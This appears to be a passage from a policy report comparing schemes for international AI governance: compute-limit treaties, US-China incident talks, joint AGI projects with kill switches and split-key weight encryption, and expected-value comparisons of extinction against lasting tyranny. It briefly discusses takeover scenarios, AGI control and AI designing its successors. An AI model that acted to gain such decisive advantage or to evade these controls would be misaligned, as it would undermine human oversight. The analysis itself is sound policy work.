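Their ban on research is meant to avoid this outcome by slowing the improvement. Restricting researchers makes the computers easier to police. A single leak could still matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

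Plan A takes the opposite approach and publishes the research. A reader of *AI 2040* objects that somebody might then publish an algorithm efficient enough to make limits on large clusters useless. Kokotajlo expects a secret project using smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones, but this is less reassuring once the open projects have paused at an agreed level. With efficiency tripling every year, a project with 1 per cent of a country's original chips could, after a little over four years, match what all of them could have trained at the start. This depends partly on how many improvements work only at large scale. One reader of the plan thinks about 90 per cent do, which would leave small secret projects much weaker.

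A limit on the total number of chips may stay effective longer than a limit on single training runs. Researchers use chips to test new algorithms as well as to train finished models, and Kokotajlo thinks the speed of AI progress depends heavily on how much compute is available. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, though mainly to stop a member from stockpiling them before leaving the treaty.

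Another weakness of training limits is that a finished model can help design its successor. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to help much with this, and they warned that once it could, inspectors would have to monitor how models were used as well as how they were trained. Kokotajlo now complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before anyone else's. Inspectors would probably have to look at a model's work to tell whether it was designing a better AI or writing ordinary software, and this would expose trade secrets and private conversations. A treaty that began after such models were in wide use would need more intrusive inspections from the start.

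### What the United States and China have agreed

No government has accepted limits like those in either plan. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their regular trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The next day both governments published statements promising a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue in November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

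A near miss earlier in the year shows what such a channel might be for. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air when a senior analyst noticed the mistake and stopped the operation. Huxiu thinks the incident led to the channel, mainly because the talks began two days after CNN's report, but neither government has confirmed a connection.

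The United States and China have not agreed on what counts as an incident. Huxiu reports that they disagree over who decides what is a serious threat to national security, and that China opposes a definition that one side could set alone. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government may also hesitate to report an accident that reveals how advanced its AI is.

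Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover human oversight and how to test advanced models before release (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The two presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump opposed global regulation of AI because it could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Press accounts describe this exchange but no working session on how to test models.

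The most specific result came from Bessent, who said after the meeting that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a 2024 US-China understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But he also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover much more. Using a drone that chose its own target might break this broader promise but not the narrower one. The same might be true of approving a machine's list of targets without reading it, depending on what "involved" means. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the promise will work in practice.

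These agreements resemble the first stage of the path that Scher and colleagues suggest governments might take toward their proposed treaty. That stage would include jointly ruling out some uses of AI and promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other essential services. The two leaders have made a similar declaration, but they have announced no such promise about cyberattacks and have agreed to nothing that would slow development.

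American chip policy is moving away from both plans. Scher and colleagues would reward members for joining by letting them trade chips freely under supervision, and Friedman suggests offering relief from export controls in return for compliance. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative had already excluded export controls from the talks.

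Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before any treaty, then invite China to do the same. Because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress, he expects that slowing the United States would slow China too. This would avoid the argument over who moves first, but it requires an American government willing to restrain its companies without a Chinese promise in return. The American and Chinese presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.

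## A joint international project to build advanced AI

A joint project has to stop every competitor in a race but one, so it needs most of what a ban needs, including chip limits and inspectors to enforce them. It also creates an organisation that has the most powerful AI in the world and must be restrained. Any great power could have defied the 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic plants by seizing the plants on its own soil, but a project that built superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to defy.

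The case for taking this risk is that somebody will probably build AGI anyway, and that a builder with no close rivals could pause without being overtaken when its systems became dangerous.

### How a laboratory could become a government

In a note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar describe how the first project to build AGI could become a world government. For this to happen, the project's board would have to control the AGI, superintelligence would have to follow quickly and bring a decisive advantage, and the board would have to keep its power.

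The board can control its AGI only if people can control an AGI at all. A reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a copy of the note, argued that humans would stay in charge only if the AGI deleted itself after giving governments the means to prevent another AGI. The founders could also train the AI to refuse certain orders no matter who gives them, which would deny the board the final say.

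Whether superintelligence would follow quickly depends on how fast AI can improve itself, which nobody knows. MacAskill now thinks it more likely than he once did that the acceleration will be fairly modest.

Whoever gained a decisive advantage from AI would need time to use it, because an army of robots takes longer to build than a capable model. Other countries could respond in the meantime by making threats or cutting off supplies. MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely builder to end up ruling the world, because its own government can take it over. A coalition of states would be harder to stop than a single state. It would have more military force and fewer enemies outside it, and it could include the whole supply chain for chips, all of which would also help it end a race.

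Even then, the project could give up its power by publishing its models or handing them to several governments, but nobody could force it to.

If control, superintelligence, a decisive advantage and the decision to keep that advantage each had a 50 per cent chance once the previous steps had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. Other outcomes would be more likely, but that chance is high enough for it to matter who is on the board.

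### Who should lead, vote and benefit

MacAskill and Hadshar hold their conclusions weakly. They claim only that the possibility of an unplanned world government makes each arrangement more attractive than it would otherwise be.

They want governments to lead the project, because a company's chief executive or largest shareholders would probably control any AGI the company built. This is in tension with their view that a company is the easiest builder to restrain, and they concede that governments face fewer checks than companies do. But they argue that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, probably in haste and without its allies.

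They want several governments involved, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it. But they would give votes only to democracies, partly because the United States would never hand so much power to the whole world. They also want decision-makers with many different moral views, and they point out that most of this gain comes well before everyone is represented. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while moving from several hundred million to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. This argument is reasonable if the aim is variety, but it is less reassuring to the people left out, and the votes would still belong to a handful of leaders.

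MacAskill and Hadshar of Forethought reject the two simplest voting rules. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country might take control by multiplying its population with future technology such as artificial wombs or digital citizens. They therefore prefer fixed voting weights, though they admit that these could become very unfair over time. The veto in the UN Charter shows how hard such a privilege is to remove.

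Their remedy is to make the arrangement temporary, because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and later designers could think for longer and get help from AGI. Meanwhile, countries outside the project would need large benefits and credible promises about their independence. Otherwise they might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

### The original Intelsat

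MacAskill and Hadshar's precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology to build the network alone. But it wanted to win friends in developing countries during the Cold War, and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a system with other nations. Two years later, the United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries.

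Members paid in capital and received profits, satellite service and technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. A member's votes depended on its use of the system, at first measured by its expected share of long-distance telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent.

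For 14 kinds of important decision, however, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the vote. The Europeans had about 31 per cent, so they could block these decisions by voting together. If 60 days passed without agreement on budgets, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which was the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States could then go ahead without Europe, but it still needed some allies. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

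Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional networks. Members privatised the organisation in 2001, after competition had grown and the Cold War had ended.

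The United States gave up control of Intelsat on schedule, which is encouraging because dominant states rarely do this with a technology. But it had promised to renegotiate to get a quick agreement on favourable terms. It expected its technical lead to shrink, and it cared most about early decisions such as which kind of satellite to use. A lead in AGI might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to accept a smaller role. AGI would also matter far more to armed forces. The Soviet Union could tolerate Intelsat, and set up a small rival network in 1971, because telephone satellites posed little military threat to it.

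### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's design and a draft treaty. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but thinks people can criticise a concrete plan more usefully than a vague one.

The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Together they have about 760 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares, but the companies would have no votes.

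Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth it because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop for months at the most dangerous points. As with any lead, though, a frightened rival might steal its technology or attack first.

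#### Countries outside the project

A country that did not join could still be "in good standing" if it trained no models above the limit without permission and did not attack members. It could then buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

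The plan also reserves 10 per cent of the shares for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, a country of 50 million people would receive about $575 million a year, or roughly $11 a person. The American share of the profits would be about $1,500 a person, although Americans would have paid for their shares by investing.

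#### Switches and split keys

Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill worries most that the United States might take over the data centres once they had produced AGI, so the leaders of all the founding countries would have kill switches. If any one of them could use a switch alone, even New Zealand could halt the project, and the United States might refuse to allow that. A milder version would give each founding country its own portion of the chips, which it could destroy if others broke the agreement.

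The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them so that two-thirds of the founders had to cooperate to unlock them. One known method turns the secret key into a point on a curve and gives each founder a different point on the same curve. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. With a suitably complicated curve, any six founders could work out the key, but five would learn nothing about it. This protects a model in storage, but computers need the unlocked weights to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre might still obtain them.

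#### A vote on releasing a model

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Later members could buy 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would be set aside for countries in good standing. Votes would be proportional to shares, and ordinary matters would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone.

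Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what the AI may be trained to value, deploying a model and amending the treaty. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, these decisions require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty mentions only the votes.

Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model, but Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand want more safety tests. Suppose also that the eight smaller founders have equal shares of just under 2 per cent each. Five of the nine founders are in favour, one short of the required two-thirds, so the four can block the decision with less than 8 per cent of the shares between them. If one of them changes its mind, the two-thirds requirement for founders is met.

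Under the draft treaty, the four could easily lose. At the start, only the founders would have bought shares, and the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 per cent. It would not need a single ally:

| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | Two-thirds of the total | Votes the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 44.7 | None |
| Founders' shares, and all 23 for sale to later members | 90 | 60 | 8 |
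| All shares | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |

The second row assumes that countries buy all the shares on sale, since companies' shares have no votes. It also assumes that shares set aside for non-members have no votes, though the draft is unclear on this. The United States and its four supporters would then have 59.5 votes, just short of the 60 they need.

The allies could never outvote the United States. If all eight wanted to withdraw a dangerous model and the United States disagreed, the motion would fail, and they would have to use the kill switches or accept the result. The founders' test is therefore the most valuable safeguard in the voting rules, and a final treaty would need to include it.

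### Three alternatives

#### One laboratory for everyone

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a secure institution that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. Its researchers would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded, and would otherwise wait for a breakthrough.

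All countries could join the project and share its benefits. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil include China among the major powers that would have to agree, and suggest export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out. They also want a kill switch for AI systems outside the project, with regular drills in which a government might, for example, withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes to check that it can.

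MAGIC would rely heavily on secrecy. Staff would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and be barred from similar work after leaving. They could go to prison for revealing secrets. These rules would make theft harder, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to discover the consortium's mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that a small network of laboratories with independent scientific direction might preserve more competing ideas, though with somewhat weaker security. They do not specify a voting rule or an end date, and they leave the question of political feasibility to others.

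#### Shares in an AGI company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggests leaving development to one or more companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Even America's rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would regulate safety and promise not to seize the companies.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Ownership of the world's shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Both are extremely unequal. Ownership is also not the same as control. In one of Bostrom's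 examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and shares that might go to founders carry 1,000. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread.

Bostrom also thinks property rights may be more dependable than treaties. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to share atomic technology after the war unless both sides decided to stop. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. A foreign shareholder, by contrast, could sue in an American court for compensation. But one of Bostrom's own examples shows how slow this can be. The American army seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux in 1980. They have refused the money because they want the land. Investors who lost their say over a superintelligence might also find money an inadequate substitute.

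*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* cites Wei Dai's objection that the model would richly reward founders and early investors for work that made catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that they followed the rules of the time, and that governments could tax enormous gains more heavily without confiscating them.

#### A convention after a short pause

MacAskill's convention, another proposal that Forethought published in January 2026, would decide how to govern AI shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once a panel of experts, guided by technical tests, announced that AI was about to accelerate progress dramatically. During that month, governments would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, and the protection of democracy once machines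 could replace soldiers and police. Any country that verifiably paused too could send delegates, although MacAskill expects the United States to make most of the decisions.

A month is very little time to write several treaties, so most of the drafting would have to happen beforehand. MacAskill thinks the promise of a convention would encourage this early work, and that delegates could extend the pause. The plan works best if the acceleration takes months or a few years. If it took days, the convention would meet too late. The experts might also sound the alarm too early, or governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for an intelligence explosion that never came.

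| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Open Global Investment | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | One project, through hired companies | One international institution | One or more companies | Existing developers, unless the treaties change this |
| Who decides | Member governments, with 52% for the US | Not specified | Shareholders and the host government | Mostly the US, with advice from delegates |
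| China's place | May buy shares later | A member from early on | May buy shares, up to a limit | May attend if it pauses |
| Rival projects | Need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, unless governments add a ban | Pause for a month |
| Time limit | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | None | None, but meant only for the period before superintelligence | One month, with possible extensions |

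### Leaving China out

China could see MacAskill's proposed project as an American alliance, which could make the race worse. He lists this as a disadvantage compared with a project under the UN. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept its inclusion, and he relies on open membership and the benefits for outsiders to calm China's fears.

Membership would not give China much protection. Even if it bought every share on sale, it would have 23 of 90 votes, or about 26 per cent, which is too few to block a major decision. In return, it would have to stop its own most advanced training. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about majority voting in 1946. The promise not to violate other countries' sovereignty is also weakest when China would need it most, because once the project had a decisive advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking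 that promise.

Bostrom suggests making such promises more credible by giving several countries a cryptographic key each. Data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries regularly signalled their approval. If China held a key, it could help stop the project but could not stop it alone. He designed this scheme to protect foreign investors, but a joint project could use it too. Bostrom doubts that owning shares would persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects at present, though it might make them hurry less.

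MAGIC avoids the problem by including China, but it assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to give up their separate projects. If they could agree on that, they might also be able to agree on a ban.

### Whether the coalition would stay democratic

MacAskill and Hadshar defend a coalition on the grounds that several leaders are less likely to all want autocracy than one leader is. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If four leaders would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

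This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are unrelated, but authoritarian movements often spread between countries. Suppose each leader's chance of having authoritarian ambitions is 80 per cent in one period out of ten and about 13 per cent in the others. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all four leaders are authoritarian at once is now about 4 per cent, some 25 times higher than if their ambitions were unrelated. Elections would also replace the leaders several times before 2045, and any of the new groups might be entirely authoritarian.

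The calculation also assumes that four leaders have to cooperate, but under the proposed voting rules, the American president alone would control ordinary decisions. The draft treaty might at first give the president control of major decisions too.

Two further reasons for confidence, according to Forethought, are that each member would demand safeguards for fear of domination by the others, and that the typical leader of a democracy is less likely to want dictatorship than a leader picked at random. Public opinion offers limited support. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the eight countries they consider the most likely members, the figure was still 31 per cent.

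### Whether a temporary project would step down

The draft treaty says that members will make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. It does not say what happens if they fail to agree. If the old rules continued, the United States could keep its majority by rejecting every alternative.

The deadline for renegotiation may also come too late. If AGI led to superintelligence within a year, the project could have a decisive advantage for four years before that deadline. The other governments would then be asking for a share of power from an organisation that no longer needed their chips or scientists. Intelsat's other members were in a better position in 1973, because their own satellite technology was improving and the network needed ground stations in their countries.

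MacAskill and Hadshar argue for waiting because people will understand the problem much better after AGI arrives. A treaty could keep this advantage while protecting weaker members by specifying a default. For example, the American vote could fall to 40 per cent at the deadline, or the weights could stay locked until the members reached a new agreement. MacAskill's convention addresses the same problem by meeting earlier, while other countries can still withhold equipment or make credible military threats. Those countries would have more bargaining power then, but they would know less about what they were bargaining over.

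### Losing the checks outside the project

Merging AI projects removes rivals who could expose each other's mistakes or resist a seizure of power by insiders. For this reason, Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* that merging Western projects would be bad, although they thought the question very unclear. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single winner, concedes that centralisation may still be the best option, because many separate developers would find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

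MacAskill agrees that a joint project would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He tentatively prefers it because it would make racing less likely, and because the alternative might be a project under one government. But he has become more hesitant, because he now expects a slower acceleration and thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. If he is right on both points, there is less need for a single builder.

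Bostrom would keep the company separate from the state, so that a new system would need approval from both the company and its host government. A state project would need only the government's approval. This check weakens if the government becomes the company's main customer or puts its own people on the board, as it might during a crisis.

A joint project could also be limited to the first and most expensive stage of training, carried out under close monitoring. It would then supply the resulting model to several competing companies to turn into products. The project could not then charge monopoly prices for AI services or use the finished systems for political lobbying. The companies would have reason to watch the project closely, but they would all depend on it for the next model, and it is not clear that anyone could stop its staff from secretly completing a model's training for their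 own use.

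## How to weigh catastrophe against lasting tyranny

A ban, an inspectorate or a joint project would each lower the chance of catastrophe but add some chance of a tyranny that nobody could end. 80,000 Hours takes both dangers seriously and says it does not know how to weigh them against each other. People can use arithmetic to help find where they disagree, but not to settle the choice.

### A simple comparison

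Suppose the future can go in three ways. A good future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a lasting tyranny is worth v, which is negative if the tyranny is worse than having no future at all. With a race, the chance of extinction is r and the chance of lasting tyranny is u. With a common authority, the chances are q and t. The expected values are:

Race: 1 − r − u(1 − v)

Authority: 1 − q − t(1 − v)

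The authority is therefore better when

r − q > (t − u)(1 − v).

The left side is the reduction in the chance of extinction. The right side is the added chance of tyranny, multiplied by how much worse a tyranny is than a good future.

Nobody knows the true figures. These are only illustrative:

| Outcome | With a race | With an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | r = 20% | q = 8% |
| Lasting tyranny | u = 5% | t = 15% |
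| Good future | 75% | 77% |

The authority reduces the chance of extinction by 0.12 and raises the chance of tyranny by 0.10. If tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction (v = 0), the benefit is 0.12 and the harm is 0.10, so the authority is slightly better. If tyranny is as far below extinction as a good future is above it (v = −1), the harm doubles to 0.20 and the race is better. The two options are equally good at v = −0.2.

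### Which number matters most

At v = 0 the authority leads by only 0.02, so a mistake about any of the four probabilities could reverse the result. The table gives the authority's lead after halving or doubling one probability and leaving the others alone:

| Probability changed | Lead if halved | Lead if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| r (extinction with a race) | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| q (extinction with an authority) | +0.06 | −0.06 |
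| u (tyranny with a race) | −0.005 | +0.07 |
| t (tyranny with an authority) | +0.095 | −0.13 |

v can matter more than any of these because it has no lower limit. At v = −5, the authority is worse than the race by 0.48. But v matters only if the authority makes tyranny more likely than the race does. If u, the chance of tyranny under the race, were also 15 per cent, the right side would be zero and the authority would be better however terrible tyranny was. Raising u only from 5 to 10 per cent would make the authority better at v = −1. Someone who is convinced that tyranny is worse than extinction therefore still needs to estimate how likely a race is to end in tyranny.

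Katzke and Futerman think a race might quite often lead to tyranny. A race leaves little time or openness for political oversight, so the superintelligence it produced would come from an unaccountable process. They doubt that liberal democracy would survive even an American victory. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

There are also reasons to raise t. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that attackers might take over a chip-control system's kill switches and that its records would attract thieves. Companies might use the regulator against their competitors. Some of these dangers would also exist in a race if governments took control of their own countries' chips.

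### Ord's classification

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts both extinction and permanent tyranny as existential catastrophes. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form with "little or no value".

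Ord's main example of a dystopia is a "world in chains", ruled by a totalitarian state like the one in Orwell's *1984*. Indoctrination and surveillance are so thorough that the few dissidents cannot find each other, and no outside power exists to help them. He considers this nearly equivalent to extinction if it lasts forever, because almost every other possible future is gone.

He also distinguishes dystopias by who wants them. An enforced dystopia is one that a few people impose on the rest. A desired dystopia is one that most people want, perhaps because they do not see what is wrong with it. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but nobody can change. An authority without a tyrant at its head could therefore still cause an existential catastrophe, for example through a worldwide ban that even its own officials would like to lift, if the ban lasted forever and kept humanity from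 most of what it might have achieved.

Ord's definition puts v near 0, where the illustrative authority is slightly better. But that definition covers only tyrannies that never end. Ord told Andy Fitch in a Los Angeles Review of Books interview that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. A tyranny of 1,000 years would last 0.1 per cent of that time. Even if each of those years were as bad as a good year is good, the whole future would still be worth 0.998, provided that people recovered fully afterwards. But for someone who cares mainly about people now alive and their grandchildren, v could still be very low.

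The same reasoning reduces r, because anyone who counts only permanent tyrannies in t should also count only permanent catastrophes in r. The Black Death killed between 20 and 50 per cent of Europeans without destroying civilisation there, and Ord notes that separate groups of people have founded civilisations at least seven times. A war that killed half of humanity would be an enormous crime, but it would probably not be an existential catastrophe on his definition.

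Published estimates of "existential risk" cannot be used directly in the formula. William MacAskill of Forethought has pointed out that people easily confuse the term with the risk of extinction, although humanity can survive some existential catastrophes. Lasting tyranny can be one of these, so using such an estimate for r would count tyranny twice.

MacAskill's research group also disputes the idea that futures are either excellent or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that only such a sharp division would justify focusing only on existential risk. 80,000 Hours describes an intermediate case in which one large country becomes permanently totalitarian while the others stay free. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, replied that most ways of locking in a bad future would probably leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been.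 If so, v is usually below 0.1.

### Whether tyranny can be worse than extinction

80,000 Hours describes lasting totalitarianism as a fate as bad as extinction or worse. In a 2017 report quoted in an Annabaa article (2020), the Global Priorities Project, a British research group, warned that a long and particularly brutal global tyranny "could arguably be worse than complete extinction".

The argument has three premises. Nobody suffers in an empty world, so extinction is worth 0. Some lives contain so much suffering that they are worse than no life. A regime with complete control could force most people to live such lives, in greater numbers and for longer than any past regime. If all three are true, v is negative, and it falls further as the population grows.

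The third premise is the weakest. Rulers who want obedience have reason to make disobedience painful, but not to make everyone's life unbearable. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, yet most survivors presumably did not wish they had died too. Ordinary people under Stalin and Mao fell in love and raised children. This evidence is limited because people can cling to a life that is not worth living, and we cannot ask those who died whether their lives were worth living. A future ruler whose machines did all the work would also have less need to keep the population healthy.

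Huemer (2020) sets out a "case for tyranny", arguing that freedom combined with advancing technology produces existential risk. As an extreme example, suppose freedom brings a 90 per cent chance of extinction, a 5 per cent chance of tyranny and a 5 per cent chance of a good future, while submitting to a tyrant guarantees tyranny but prevents extinction. Submission is then better only if life under the tyrant has more than about 5 per cent of the value of a good future. Someone who thinks such a life is no better than extinction should refuse even this bargain.

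People can also disagree about v because they disagree about how bad extinction would be. When Ord was younger, he tried to console himself with the thought that extinction would not be bad, since nobody would be left to regret it. He now compares this to Epicurus's argument that death is not bad for the person who dies, and says that both overlook the good that is lost. But some philosophers hold that people who never exist lose nothing.

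This changes v because the scale measures tyranny against the gap between extinction and a good future. Suppose two people agree that a tyranny would be 10 units worse than extinction. One counts the happiness of all future generations and puts a good future at +100, so v is −0.1 and the authority is narrowly better. The other counts future suffering but gives no weight to creating happy people, and puts a good future at +5, so v is −2 and the authority is much worse. Ord finds views of the second kind implausible, and adds that most of them would still give reason to protect future generations from other catastrophes, such as an unrecoverable collapse.

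A tyranny also leaves some chance of escape unless it is permanent, whereas extinction leaves none. Suppose a tyranny would be worth −1 if it never ended, but might give way to a good future early enough that the lost years hardly matter. If the chance of that is more than 40 per cent, the tyranny's expected value is above −0.2, the break-even point in the example. The fall of past tyrannies gives some hope, but they all had neighbours, which a global tyranny would not have.

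### How the two dangers affect each other

Caplan warns that a tyrannical authority might be bad at preventing extinction, a link the formula leaves out. Suppose an authority has a 20 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical, and a quarter of such tyrannies end in extinction. This gives a 15 per cent chance of lasting tyranny and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. If the possibility of extinction under a non-tyrannical authority adds another 3 percentage points, the totals match the original t and q. A safeguard that halved the chance of becoming tyrannical would then cut t to 7.5 per cent and q to about 6 per cent. Limits on an authority's power can therefore reduce the risks of both tyranny and extinction, as long as they do not stop it from doing its work.

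*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further, arguing that giving power to a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. If q is higher than r, there is no good reason to create an authority that also adds to the danger of tyranny.

War also connects the dangers of catastrophe and tyranny. Ord told Fitch that ruling out a war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk in the coming century. An authority the great powers agreed to would probably make such a war less likely, but an attempt to impose an authority could start one.

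### How little the estimates are worth

Scientists usually measure a small probability by counting how often something happens in many trials. Ord suggests that this might take at least ten occurrences in 1,000 opportunities, but nobody can observe even one human extinction and then revise the estimate. He relies instead on judgements based on the best available evidence, and concedes that these may lead people to overreact.

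Suppose each of the four probabilities in the example is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, and the errors are independent. At v = 0, the comparison is then typically wrong by about 10 points, five times the authority's lead. If the errors follow a bell curve, the authority has only about a 58 per cent chance of being better. That is still a reason to prefer it if the choice is easy to reverse, but a poor reason to create something permanent.

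For the next century, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then tries to establish it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplied together, these give about 0.3 per cent, far below the illustrative t and below Caplan's 5 per cent for a much longer period. If an authority added only 0.3 points to the risk of tyranny and cut the risk of extinction by 12 points, having it would be better than not having it unless v was below −39. But the estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, and a strong authority might be able to prevent that resistance.

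A more careful estimate of t would break it into steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not establish permanent disempowerment unless one can also explain how the power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. A t of 15 per cent might represent a 30 per cent chance of serious abuse and a 50 per cent chance that nobody can reverse it. If the chance that courts, members and rival states fail to reverse it were only 20 per cent, t would fall to 6 per cent, and the authority would be better even at v = −1. The same steps apply to u, since people might also overthrow the winner of a race.

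### Authorities of different strengths

Comparing a race with a single kind of authority can hide a better choice. Suppose an inspectorate would prevent fewer catastrophes than an international monopoly on AI, but would be much harder to turn into a tyranny. With these further illustrative numbers, the expected values are:

| Arrangement | Extinction | Lasting tyranny | Value at v = 0 | Value at v = −1 |
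|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Inspectorate | 14% | 6% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Monopoly | 8% | 15% | 0.77 | 0.62 |

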